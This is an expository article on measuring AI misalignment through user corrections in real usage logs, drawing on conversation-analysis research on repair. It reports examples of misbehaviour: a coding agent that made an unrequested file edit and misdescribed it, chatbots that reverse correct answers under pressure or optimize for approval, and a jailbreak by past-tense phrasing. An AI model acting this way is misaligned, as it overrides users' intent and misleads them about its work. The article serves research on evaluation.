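# User corrections in real usage logs as a measure of AI misalignment

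## User corrections and what they might reveal

A user correction is a message in which a user treats what an AI system just said or did as wrong and tries to put it right, by restating a request, rejecting an answer or repeating an order to stop. AI companies and university researchers have begun to search records of real use for corrections because they may offer a way to measure misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people asked for, what they meant, or the rules a company has set for its model. Counting corrections is simple to describe, but it is much less clear what the count measures.

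*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a user correcting an AI agent. A programmer working on a slide presentation asked the agent "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent answered that the slide theme detected a wide 16:9 format and switched to landscape backgrounds. It also changed the file, setting the document to a 4:3 format that it described as portrait. The programmer replied, "i want the whole presentation 16:9 landscape". Someone now had to undo the unwanted edit before anyone could work out what was odd about slide 2.

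The programmer replied without saying "no", complaining or mentioning the edit. Read alone, the reply looks like a new request, and only the two messages before it show that it is a correction. The agent also described its own edit incorrectly, since a 4:3 slide is still wider than it is tall. The programmer didn't point this out, perhaps because they didn't notice.

The system in this exchange is a coding agent, a language model connected to software that lets it act on a programmer's files. Each action, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command, is a tool call. A turn is one contribution by the user or the agent, so the exchange has three turns. A session is all the turns in one sitting, and these three are the seventh, eighth and ninth of their session. Researchers do not all use "turn" in the same way. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) counts tool calls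 per turn, so a turn there is roughly one user prompt plus all the work the agent does in response. A usage log is the stored record of sessions, made up of the user's messages, the agent's replies and, where the software saves them, the tool calls.

Researchers can't read many thousands of sessions by hand, so they usually rely on an LLM judge, a large language model that labels conversations according to written criteria. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that such models make mistakes as annotators, but they use them because the method scales, and they check the labels against those of human experts.

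Studies of coding agents call the programmer "the developer", but writing on AI policy often uses the same word for the company that trains the model. Calling the programmer the "user" and the company the "AI company" avoids this confusion.

### Three meanings of misalignment

Whether the agent in the slide exchange was misaligned depends on the standard used. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, discusses several. The first and simplest is that the agent should do what the user instructs it to do. An agent that edits a database after the user has told it to leave the database alone fails by this standard. But people rarely put everything they want into an instruction. Gabriel's examples are King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and an agent playing the racing game CoastRunners, which got a high score by going in circles and never finished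 the race.

Gabriel therefore turns to expressed intentions, where the standard is what the user meant. The agent in the slide exchange failed by this standard, though it disobeyed no order, because it took the programmer's request for an explanation as a request for a change. Tang and colleagues file the case under both misread intent and overreach. They study only instructions and intentions, two of the six alignment goals that Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) list in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, in a table drawn largely from Gabriel. They leave out the other four (preferences, desires, interests and values) because chat logs don't provide reliable evidence of them.

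Defining misalignment by the user's instructions or intentions makes the user the authority on what counts as going wrong, but a user may intend something foolish or cruel, and an agent could serve that intention perfectly. The remaining definition is a breach of the AI company's own rules for the model, or harm to people other than the user. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organizes the Spec around five values, including harm minimization and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, from outside developers who build on its models, and from users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that users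 can explicitly override some of the principles, while the "root-level" ones come only from the Spec itself. Users can now override the principle about controlling and communicating side effects, so the same unrequested edit might breach the rules in one session and not in another.

A model can break a company's rule without harming anyone, and it can hurt someone in a way the company didn't foresee when it wrote the rules.

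In principle a correction could reveal misalignment in any of these senses, but not equally well. It is at its best with instructions, because the log often lets a second reader check the user's claim. The order and the act both sit in the record, and one can compare them. (This fails when the order sits in a project file that the log does not include.)

A correction may be the only evidence of what a user intended, since nobody else knows what the user meant. This is probably the strongest reason to care about corrections, but they are also hardest to interpret when they concern intentions. Gabriel mentions, in a footnote, the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are typically partial and that people fill them in later as needed. Someone who reads a draft and writes "shorter, please" may have wanted a short text all along, or may have formed the wish on seeing a long one. The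 message is the same either way, but if the wish is new, there was no earlier intention for the AI to depart from. In the slide exchange, it seems more likely that the programmer had the wish from the start, because they had not asked for any change of format. A sceptic could still say that the agent could not have known the programmer wanted 16:9 until turn nine, but even then, the agent had acted on a guess when it could have asked.

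User corrections are a poor guide to whether a model has broken company rules or harmed other people. If a user asks for help deceiving a relative and gets it, the user has nothing to correct, and the relative is not in the conversation to object. Sheahan (2026) makes a related observation in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, which is that when advice harms a third person, there are two parties the model may be misaligned with. Corrections can even be misleading, as when a user angrily tells a model to try again after it follows its rules and declines a harmful request. They are a better guide when the misbehavior affects the user, for instance when a model says it has finished work that it has not done.

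In a passage of the Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI counts it as a failing when a model "optimizes for immediate approval". A correction is a sign of immediate disapproval, so a model that simply pleased its users would draw few corrections and still fall short of OpenAI's rules.

Measuring misalignment by user corrections fits awkwardly with two common uses of the word. Many people would call an agent that tries to follow an instruction but writes faulty code incompetent, not misaligned. Tang and colleagues count such cases as misalignment if the user pushes back, because the agent did not correctly do what the user asked. Some AI researchers also use the word for systems that would seek power once deployed, a worry that Shen and colleagues list among the challenges of alignment. A user might notice and correct a clumsy attempt to seek power, but would not correct one that the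 system concealed well.

### Why look at real use

AI companies test their models before release, but those tests aren't enough, partly because of the tasks they contain. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, mostly consist of curated tasks with well-defined solutions that a program can verify, as Baumann and colleagues point out about software engineering. In real use, a user might start with a vague idea, look at what the agent produces, and only then say what matters.

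Tests of agents often don't include a user. Tang and colleagues mainly criticize earlier research on failing agents for this. It uses set tasks with no real programmer involved, so it can show whether the agent solved the task but not how a person discovered the problem or dealt with it. A test might well have asked the slide agent to convert a presentation to 4:3, and the agent might well have passed. Some newer benchmarks include a simulated user, which helps, but their designers still have to decide what that user wants and will object to, which is what one would like to learn from real people.

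The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the wider problem an "evaluation gap". Benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and error-prone models can score about as well as more reliable ones. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. For example, a harmful request can get past safety training because the user phrases it in the past tense. According to the report, understanding the risk requires studying real deployments, how different users interact with a system, and what happens as a result. Sheahan, writing for OpenAI, likewise expects some "unknown unknowns" to appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

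Governments also want better ways to monitor AI systems after release. In March, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a report on the challenges of such monitoring, based on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review. It records repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. Corrections are an attractive source of evidence because users make them in the course of their work, whereas ratings and surveys require extra effort. Researchers call this kind of evidence implicit feedback. A correction is also recorded alongside the behaviour that prompted it, and users often say what they wanted instead.

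Pre-release tests are still necessary. Users can correct an error only after it happens, which is too late for some errors. Testers can also repeat the same task on two models under the same conditions, which isn't possible with logs of different people's requests.

### From an error to a published number

A published count of corrections is the last link in a chain, and anyone who wants to learn about the model from it has to reason backwards along the whole length:

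1. The model errs, by whichever standard of misalignment the study has adopted.
2. The user notices. This is easy with a sideways slide and hard with a wrong figure in a long spreadsheet.
3. The user says so. Plenty of people would fix the slide by hand, put up with it or close the program, and none of these leaves a correction in the conversation.
4. The log keeps it. Some users do not share their data, and some software stores the conversation without the tool calls, so that a reader sees the complaint but cannot tell what the agent did.
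5. A classifier finds it. A classifier is any program that sorts items into categories, and in recent work it is usually an LLM judge.
6. Someone publishes a count, normally as a correction rate, which means choosing what to divide by.

Some errors are missed at each step, and things that are not errors can be counted. A user may mistakenly "correct" a right answer or phrase a change of plan as a complaint, and a classifier may mislabel an innocent remark as an objection.

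Precision and recall are the standard measures of how well the classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged turns that really are corrections, and recall is the share of all corrections that the classifier flags. Suppose a log holds 1,000 user turns, 50 of which are corrections, and an LLM judge flags 40 turns, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If both figures are known, multiplying the number of flagged turns by precision and dividing by recall gives the true number of corrections (40 × 0.75 / 0.6 = 50).

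Recall is harder to establish than precision. To check precision, a person reads the 40 flagged turns. The 20 missed corrections are spread among the other 960 turns, so a person who read a random tenth of those, 96 turns, would expect to find about two. An estimate based on two cases is unreliable, so researchers need either to read many more turns or to find a better way of choosing which ones to read.

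Even a judge with perfect recall would find only the errors that users corrected. If the model made 200 errors in those 1,000 turns, and users noticed 100 of them and corrected 50, once each, then the judge's 30 genuine finds represent 15% of the errors. If the company then releases a version that makes just as many errors, but subtler ones, users might notice only 50 and correct 25. With the same recall and the same 10 false alarms, the judge would flag 25 turns instead of 40. The published figure would fall by more than a third even though the number of errors hadn't changed.

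The correction rate also depends on the divisor. In the three turns about slide 2, one of the two user turns is a correction, so the rate is 50% per user turn. The share of sessions with a correction is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the programmer had corrected the agent ten more times.

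## How people repair misunderstandings in conversation

Sociologists and linguists described how people correct one another in conversation decades before anyone searched chat logs for corrections. Researchers in their field, conversation analysis, work from recordings of ordinary conversation, which they transcribe in detail, including pauses and half-finished words. They use the term "repair" for the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding.

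The founding paper on repair is *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, by Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977). They preferred "repair" to "correction" because much of what they had recorded involved no mistake. One speaker, trying to remember a name, says "what was it" and then remembers it. Another starts to say that the bell rang, then stops and says that the doorbell rang, although nothing was wrong with "bell". Some mistakes also go unrepaired. A woman selling cosmetics says of two perfumes "which is the newest fragrances", and her customer answers "uh huh". They call whatever a repair addresses the trouble source, and they conclude that anything in a conversation can become one. Counting repairs is therefore a poor way to count errors, even in a conversation between two people.

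### Who notices the trouble and who fixes it

Starting a repair and completing it are separate jobs, and different people can do them. If "self" is the person who produced the trouble source and "other" is anyone else, there are four combinations:

- Self-initiated self-repair: a speaker catches the trouble and fixes it. "I'll see you on Tuesday, I mean Wednesday."
- Other-initiated self-repair: a listener points to the trouble and the speaker fixes it. Someone says that the train leaves at nine, a friend asks "nine?", and the answer is "ten, sorry".
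- Self-initiated other-repair: a speaker gets stuck and a listener helps. "I ran into the plumber, what's his name," says one, and the other says "Marek".
- Other-initiated other-repair: a listener both spots the trouble and fixes it. Someone says that the shop shuts at six, and a friend says "five".

Speakers correct themselves far more often than listeners correct them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference, a term that here describes how conversation is organized, not what people want. The speaker gets the first chance to make a repair, either during the turn or just after it. Listeners usually hold back, often leaving a short silence in which the speaker can try again. Even a listener who clearly knows the right word tends to point out the problem and let the speaker fix it. In one recording, Ken says he likes that waiter over there, Al asks "wait-er?", and Ken says "waitress,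 sorry".

When listeners do correct someone outright, they often phrase the correction as a guess, and it can be wrong. For example, when Ben tells his friends to listen to the pigeons, Bill says "quail, I think". Ben considers this for a second and a half and then insists that it's a pigeon.

### Misunderstandings that surface in the reply

Most user corrections that bear on misalignment come after the AI has replied, and *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) gives the best account of how such repairs work between people. In this account, each turn shows how its speaker understood the turn before. A person who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" shows, without trying to, that they heard a question, thought it was finished, and didn't take it as an invitation to describe their health at length. The first speaker can then discover a misunderstanding from the reply.

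Suppose a guest asks, "Is there any milk?" and the host says, "Plenty, no need to buy any." The guest says, "No, I meant could I have some." The guest's correction is called a third-position repair because it comes in third position, after the misunderstood question and the reply that reveals the misunderstanding.

Schegloff finds that these repairs have up to four parts, almost always in the same order. The speaker first signals that a repair is coming, usually with "no". If the other person has just apologized or made an excuse, the speaker accepts it ("that's okay"). The speaker then rejects the wrong understanding and supplies the right one, typically starting with "I mean". For example, during a hurricane, a press officer in a civil defence headquarters asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open. When the engineer began pointing out shelters, the press officer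 said, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads."

Speakers can leave out any of the parts. The programmer who wrote "i want the whole presentation 16:9 landscape" left out the opener, the rejection and "I mean". Someone searching a log for "no" and "I meant" would miss this correction, though they would find the press officer's.

Repair can also come later than the third turn. On a radio phone-in, a teenage caller talked about young people who "rob", and the conversation continued for a page and a half of transcript before the host mentioned a kid robbing a store. The caller then explained that he had meant school vandalism and broken windows. Until then, nothing had shown him that the host had a different crime in mind. Similarly, a person who tells a coding agent "no, what I asked for was..." may be repairing a misunderstanding of a request made an hour earlier.

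In a third-position repair, the trouble source is the speaker's own first turn. When the press officer says "I mean on the roads", they rework their own question, which had not mentioned roads or shelters, without accusing the engineer of carelessness. When a user writes "No, I meant the other file", the log shows a gap between what the user intended and what the AI did, which is misalignment by the standard of intentions. The correction alone doesn't show whether a better reader would have picked the right file, because a vague request and a careless reading can lead to the same third turn.

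A speaker can make this kind of repair only if they understand the reply well enough to see what went wrong with it. Another caller, whose driving licence was suspended, told a radio host that he worked in a driving school. The host, apparently wondering how an instructor could work without a licence, asked what he did there. The caller had no idea that the host took him for an instructor, and replied, "Excuse me?" A user who gets two pages of unfamiliar code from an AI is in a similar position, and may only be able to ask what it means.

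People also notice misunderstandings without correcting them. Schegloff describes a phone call in which Betty asks her sister Ann whether Ann's husband had gone golfing. Ann mistakes this for a question about herself and complains that she can't go out in a boat for a long time. Betty says "Awww", then asks about the golf again as if for the first time, and never tells Ann about the misunderstanding. Schegloff warns that the absence of repair doesn't guarantee that people understood each other. This is similar to a silent failure in usage logs, where a misunderstanding leaves no correction.

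### How often people need repair

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, measured how often listeners initiate repair by signalling trouble with what someone has just said. They recorded relatives and friends chatting in 12 languages from eight families on five continents, including English, Russian, Mandarin, Siwu (Ghana), Murrinh-Patha (northern Australia) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they found 2,053 cases, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

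Three formats appear in all 12 languages and make up 92% of cases on average. With an open request, such as "Huh?", the listener signals a problem without specifying where it is. With a restricted request, such as "Who?", the listener asks about one part of what the speaker said. With a restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", the listener offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm.

People who need clarification make the most specific request they can. This is considerate, because an open request such as "Huh?" takes the least effort for the listener and the most for the speaker, who normally has to repeat everything. Dingemanse and colleagues estimate that a listener makes an open request 39% of the time in good conditions and 78% of the time when there is noise during the troublesome turn, presumably because the listener did not catch enough to ask anything narrower. If the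 first request was open and didn't resolve the problem, the chance that the next one is open falls to about 17%. The request and the response to it are together no longer, on average, than the turn they fix.

These families and friends communicated successfully by making repairs, at a rate of 42 an hour. Schegloff and colleagues likewise report that the vast majority of repairs are quick and successful. The same is probably true of much work with AI. *The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations*, a study of 21 chat transcripts from various kinds of work, found that users refined style and reframed their task as well as correcting facts. It disputes the view that users' repairs are merely a response to system failure. A session with many repairs might come from a bad model, or from a demanding user with a hard task and a fairly good model.

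The rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes shouldn't be used as a human baseline for correction rates in chat logs, because Dingemanse and colleagues counted only repairs that the listener initiated. The nearest equivalents in a log are a user asking what the AI meant and an AI asking what the user meant. The count excludes user corrections such as "No, I meant the roads."

### Turns that look like corrections

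A third-position repair usually starts with "no", but Schegloff thinks it isn't disagreement, because the rest of the turn deals with the speaker's own earlier words, not the other person's opinion. He also cites research showing that people who disagree don't ordinarily start with "no". If an AI gives sales figures for 2024, a user who replies "No, I meant the 2025 sales" is clarifying the request, but one who replies "No, sales in 2024 were higher than that" is disputing the figures, and someone has to check who is right.

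People can also mistake a misunderstanding for a disagreement. In the late 1960s, a caller told a radio host that American troops were "there" under the United Nations. The host called this a "cockeyed idea" and told him to check his facts, and the two were nearly shouting by the end. The caller phoned back later with a page reference to the *World Almanac*, and they finally discovered that the caller had been talking about Korea and the host about Vietnam. In a chat log, the first call would look like a user stubbornly contesting a fact.

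Changes of mind are harder to separate from corrections of system mistakes. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells a voice assistant to transfer 50 euros to Robert and then says "No 40". Another user asks to transfer 40 euros to Robert, the system mistakes the name for "Robin", and the user says "No to Robert". According to the paper, the assistant doesn't need to tell these cases apart, since it has to fix the transfer either way. But anyone measuring misalignment has to distinguish them, because only the second user is correcting a mistake by the system.

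The user who said "No 40" may have changed their mind or may have misspoken. When a speaker fixes their own slip after a reply that revealed no misunderstanding, conversation analysts call it third-turn repair. In a recording from the 1977 paper, Hannah says that a man is going to make his own paintings, Bea says "mm hm", and Hannah corrects herself by saying "I mean his own frames". In *Third turn repair*, Schegloff distinguishes this from third-position repair, the most common kind of repair that comes this late.

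Even experts can disagree about whether a question is a follow-up request or a repair. Marty, a visiting researcher, asked a receptionist named Loes if she had a calendar. Loes said yes and reached for the one on her desk. "Do you have one that hangs on the wall?" Marty asked, and Loes said, "Oh, you want one." Some of Schegloff's colleagues thought Marty's second question was a repair, since Loes had misunderstood the first. Schegloff calls it a follow-up request because Marty did not design it as a repair with a phrase such as "No, I mean". If conversation analysts can disagree about this exchange, we should not expect a classifier to agree perfectly with its human checkers about thousands of similar ones.

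Schegloff is more interested in what Loes did. She realized from Marty's second question that she had misunderstood the first, and she said so. This is a fourth-position repair, in which the listener corrects their own misunderstanding. In a chat, a user makes one after realizing they misread the AI, and an AI makes one when it writes "Ah, you wanted the original file".

A complaint expresses a grievance but may not ask for anything to change. "This is useless" objects to a reply without correcting it, so it is weak evidence about what the user wanted. People can also hear a complaint that the speaker denies making. Bonnie told her on-and-off boyfriend that it was bugging her how many people had said "maybe" to her party. He apologized, and she said "No, that's okay" and that she understood. AIs apologize often, and a user's "no" after an apology may likewise mean that nothing is wrong.

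### Repair with earlier machines

In 1987, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman applied this way of studying talk to people's use of machines, in a study of a photocopier with a built-in help system. The copier registered button presses but not the conversation of two people puzzling over an instruction, so it could not distinguish a confident press from a desperate one. The 2026 review *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* credits Suchman with identifying two situations in which unequal access to information obstructs repair. Researchers who read logs have partly the same limitation as the copier, because they can see what a user typed but can't hear the user groan or a colleague ask "is that right?"

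Repair became a practical problem for engineers when people began talking to machines. *System and user strategies to repair conversational breakdowns of spoken dialogue* (2024), a review of 36 papers, sorts users' repair strategies into five categories and systems' strategies into six. Part of the difficulty was that users misunderstood the systems. In 2016, Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 users of conversational agents and found a large gap between what they expected and how the systems worked, according to *Repair as Representational Work* (2026).

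People also use repair methods with machines that work on other people but may not work on machines. *Upskilling people to interact with bots helps bridge the digital divide* (2023) describes a study by the linguist Doris Dippold in which participants tried to book health appointments through a chatbot. When the bot misunderstood, rephrasing the question was one of users' most common responses, but it solved the problem in only about half of cases. Reusing the bot's own wording worked more than 60% of the time, and restating the original purpose worked every time.

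The same misunderstanding might produce one correction from a user who restates their purpose and four from a user who keeps rephrasing. Counting correction turns would make the second user's AI look four times worse. Counting misalignment episodes avoids this, because an episode groups all the turns that belong to one breakdown.

### Repair with language models

Language models handle repair far more fluently than the appointment bot, but a fluent repair can still be wrong. In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) told ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." A careful listener might have asked which of the two broke, but the chatbot offered sympathy about the violin. Pütz and Esposito then used the edit button to try several third turns. When they wrote that they had meant the bottle, the chatbot apologized and got the story right. When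 they wrote that "the other thing" broke, it apologized just as politely but then said the bottle had been dropped.

In another of Pütz and Esposito's examples, a user asked a chatbot whether 9,791 is a prime number, which it is. The chatbot said no. When the user asked "Are you sure?", it apologized and said yes. When the user asked "Are you now sure?", it apologized again and went back to no. Since the user knew the answer all along, Pütz and Esposito suggest that the user was correcting the chatbot as a teacher corrects a pupil, not repairing a misunderstanding. The example also shows that an apology from the AI is not evidence that the user was right.

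Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. They used 2,511 maths questions that have an answer and 2,600 that don't, such as one about rows with minus six crayons in each. All five models answered more than half of the unanswerable questions with a number. Depending on the model, between 42% and 70% of those wrong answers also mentioned the problem with the question.

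Lachenmaier and colleagues then challenged each answer in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the specific answer was correct, or suggested that it should be 36, which was never right. On the answerable questions, GPT-4o kept over 99% of its correct answers but also more than 70% of its wrong ones. A version of DeepSeek's R1 model fixed 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to those questions but gave up 31% to 43% of its correct ones. Users might have to correct a model several times per error if it rarely changes its answers, but only once if it changes them easily, so two models with the same number of errors could have very different correction rates.

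Lachenmaier and colleagues call all three challenges third-position repair. In Schegloff's terms they aren't, because the trouble source is the model's answer, not the user's question. "Are you sure?" is closer to Al asking "wait-er?" The euro-transfer paper also uses the terms loosely, classifying the correction of "Robin" as other-repair. Readers of log studies should check each study's definitions rather than rely on the category names.

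These experiments used scripted challenges. A 2025 thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, examines spontaneous ones in WildChat-1M, a collection of people's real conversations with chatbots. It describes four ways users respond when they spot an error: contradicting the false claim, testing the chatbot with a question whose answer they already know, asking it to explain the error, and complaining. The test questions may look like ordinary requests for information. The thesis also finds that users simultaneously treat the chatbot as a broken tool and as someone answerable for its conduct.

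### What changes in typed chat

In conversation, each turn shows how the speaker understood the previous one, and this principle carries over well to chat. It may even be stronger with an agent, because its changes to a file show how it understood the request. But spoken turns are short and easy to inspect. *Repair as Representational Work* notes that generative systems return much larger outputs than earlier conversational agents did, and that users find them harder to inspect. If a reply contains thirty changes, the user's next message responds only to the ones they looked at.

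Typed chat lacks some of the signals that speech has. A half-second silence before an answer can be a sign of trouble, but a ten-minute gap in a log may mean only that the user stepped away. Speakers can also repeat a phrase slowly and stress the word that caused the problem. Users who repeat themselves in capitals may be trying to do the same, though they may also be shouting. The most common repair, in which speakers correct themselves within the same turn, is mostly missing from logs because users delete the wrong word before they send the message.

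Correcting another person risks embarrassing them, which gives people a reason to soften the correction, as in "quail, I think". They have less reason to soften a correction to a chatbot. Schegloff and colleagues noticed that outright correction seemed less rare in one setting, parents talking to children, and suggested that the same might hold for anyone who is not yet competent at something. Users may well put AI systems in this group. If so, they will correct an AI in cases where they would not have corrected a colleague, and human and AI correction rates are not comparable. The 2026 review also reports that repair depends on whom people believe they are addressing, so a more human-sounding voice might by itself change the correction rate.

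Chat software lets users repair a misunderstanding without discussing it. They can edit an earlier message, as Pütz and Esposito did, or press a button to regenerate the reply. Either action may mean that the reply was wrong, or only that the user was curious. If the log keeps only the final version, the misunderstood request and the bad reply are lost, and the session looks as if it went smoothly. Users can also abandon the conversation. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that people on that site, where nobody has to answer at once, often start repairs that nobody completes.

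The most important difference may be that the assistant seldom initiates repair. Between people, the listener catches many problems by asking "Who?" or "You mean the old one?", and Schegloff observes that few are left by third position. The models in these experiments mostly guessed, leaving the user to notice and correct the problem. A company could therefore lower its correction rate by having its assistant ask more questions, even if the assistant understood users no better. Users might not welcome the extra questions. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite studies in which models that asked for clarification did so more often than people do, and often asked generic questions that missed the real source of trouble.

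The table below uses invented examples to show how the types of repair, and the turns most easily confused with them, might appear in a log.

| Type of turn | User writes | What came before | What it suggests about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair in the same turn | "Make it a Word file, I mean a PDF" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Third-turn repair | "Typo, I meant 2025" | A correct answer about 2024, as asked | Nothing; the slip was the user's |
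| Third-position repair | "No, I meant the roads" | An answer about shelters | It missed the user's meaning, though the request may have been vague |
| Other-initiated self-repair, open | "What?" | A reply the user cannot follow | Its reply was unclear, and may hide a misunderstanding |
| Other-initiated self-repair, restricted | "Which file did you change?" | "I've updated the file" | Its reply left something out |
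| Other-initiated self-repair, as a challenge | "Are you sure?" | A factual answer | The user has doubts, which may be unfounded |
| Other-initiated other-repair | "The capital is Canberra" | "The capital is Sydney" | It made an error, if the user is right |
| Self-initiated other-repair | "It's 4 May" | "I couldn't find the deadline" | It admitted a gap and the user filled it |
| Answer to a repair the AI initiated | "Anna Berg" | "Which Anna do you mean?" | It noticed an ambiguity and asked |
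| Fourth-position repair | "Oh, you need the file itself" | A second request for a file the user had only described | Its first request may have been unclear |
| Disagreement | "I don't find that poem sad" | An interpretation of a poem | Little; opinions differ |
| Change of mind | "Actually, make it blue" | A red logo, as requested | Nothing |
| Follow-up request | "Now do slide 3" | A finished slide 2 | Nothing, or mild success |
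| Complaint | "You always do this" | Almost anything | The user is unhappy; the reason is elsewhere in the log |

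## Finding corrections in chat logs

Before chatbots, search companies looked for failed searches by checking what people typed next. Someone who types "la map", hoping for Louisiana, and gets maps of Los Angeles will probably soon type "louisiana map". In *Beyond Clicks* (2013), Hassan, Shi and colleagues at Microsoft proposed the rule that a similar query within five minutes suggests the first one failed. They also trained a model to recognize reworded queries and compared its results with human judgments. The judges had marked the first search as a failure in 98% of the cases where the model found a rewording, and the model caught 68% of all failures. But people also send similar queries within minutes when their searches succeed, for example when they look up the heights of several celebrities.

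Voice assistant logs also contain rewordings that aren't corrections. In *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017) took 1,000 pairs of similarly worded requests from the logs of a Japanese assistant and had an engineer who knew the system look for the cause of each rewording. The assistant had misheard the first request in 32% of cases and misunderstood it in 17%. In 39% it had made no error, as when a user turned the Wi-Fi on and then wanted it off. Users also seldom reworded a request after the assistant told them it couldn't do something. Such cases made up 1.4% of the errors behind rewordings, compared with 14% of all errors in an earlier study of another assistant. Sano and colleagues concluded that these users gave up.

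Engineers soon added other signals. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists interrupting the assistant, cancelling a request, leaving, and starting the next request with "no" or "I said".

To find corrections in chats with language models, researchers choose a set of logs, pair each user turn with the reply before it, decide which categories to look for, and label some conversations by hand. A classifier then labels the rest, and the researchers estimate how often it is wrong.

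### Choosing logs and pairing turns

Much of the academic work uses two public collections of chats. WildChat comes from a free service that gave people access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS) holds a million conversations with 25 models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, describe it as coming from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, and say that WildChat is closer to everyday use. People testing a model may object to things they would let pass at work, or may not bother to correct a model they will never use again. The requests also differ. According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), 77% of WildChat conversations ask the model to write something, compared with 57% in LMSYS, while role-play makes up 3% of WildChat and 9% of LMSYS.

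A conversation with only one request can't contain a correction. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) excluded these conversations from the million in LMSYS, which left 334,319. Its classifier found feedback in 115,312 of them, which is 34% of the conversations searched but only 12% of the whole collection.

Dropping conversations without a follow-up message can exclude failures. In a pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system that collects users' reports about their own chats, 61.5% of conversations had at least one follow-up message. Participants reported a failure in 30% of those and in 12% of the rest, so about a fifth of the reported failures were in conversations without a follow-up.

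Pairing a reply with the message after it makes failures much easier to detect. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) describes a classifier that had to tell whether people were satisfied with a chatbot's reply. It was right about 75% of the time when it saw only the conversation up to that reply, and about 95% when it also saw the person's next message. But these people had to write feedback whenever they got a bad reply. With ordinary users, who didn't have to, a similar score rose only from 65 to 71. (The classifier had also had no training on that second group.)

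User feedback can be paired with the wrong reply. Liu and colleagues assume that feedback is about the latest reply, but they acknowledge that users sometimes want to change an earlier one.

### Deciding what counts and labelling it by hand

Don-Yehiya and colleagues use five categories, which they adapted from an earlier scheme by Petrak and colleagues:

- Repeat or rephrase: the user asks again, perhaps in other words ("Actually, I wanted...").
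- Make aware with correction: the user says that the model was wrong and how to fix it ("No, I wanted...").
- Make aware without correction: the user says only that it was wrong ("That's incorrect").
- Ask for clarification: the user questions the answer ("Are you sure?") or asks for something that it should have included.
- Positive feedback: the user thanks or praises the model.

The first three are more or less user corrections. Clarification is mixed. The labelling instructions give "Can you provide a code solution for this?" as an example, which a conversation analyst might well call a follow-up request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also left out one of Petrak's categories, in which the user ignores an error and carries on (a silent failure), because nobody can recognize it without first checking the model's reply for errors.

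Other schemes use different categories. The detector in *TRACE* (2026) separates corrections, where the user says that the AI is wrong, from repairs, where the user redirects the conversation after a misunderstanding. It gives corrections a weight of 1, repairs and repeated requests 0.8, and signs such as frustration or giving up 0.5. The scheme for programmers' prompts in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) lets labellers answer "cannot judge", for instance when a programmer pastes an error message without comment, and this option seems wise. The scheme also treats an apology from the AI as strong evidence that the user was dissatisfied. That is riskier, because the chatbot in Pütz and Esposito's prime-number example apologized for both a right answer and a wrong one.

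For the 2024 paper, one of its three authors labelled the first 300 LMSYS conversations that had more than one user turn. Removing those that were offensive or not in English left 223, of which 77 contained 101 cases of feedback: 37 rephrasings, 18 corrections with a fix, 13 corrections without one, 24 requests for clarification and 9 positive comments. The number of corrections is 31 if only the two correction categories count, 68 if rephrasings are included, and 92 if requests for clarification are included as well.

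A second person then relabelled some of the conversations. Researchers usually report agreement between two labellers as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two people each marked 30% of turns as feedback at random, they would agree on 58% of turns (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.64. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65 for whether something is feedback at all. Liu and colleagues, who labelled their own set using the same guidelines, report 0.70 for that question and 0.60 when the labellers also had to choose the category.

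These figures are decent for a judgement of this kind, and vaguer questions give much worse ones. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to label a large sample of ChatGPT conversations. According to a blog commentary of the same title by Thoughtful Technologist, they checked the classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations, and the human labellers' kappa for interaction quality was only 0.13. When human labellers agree this little, their labels are a poor standard for checking a classifier.

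### Having a model do the labelling

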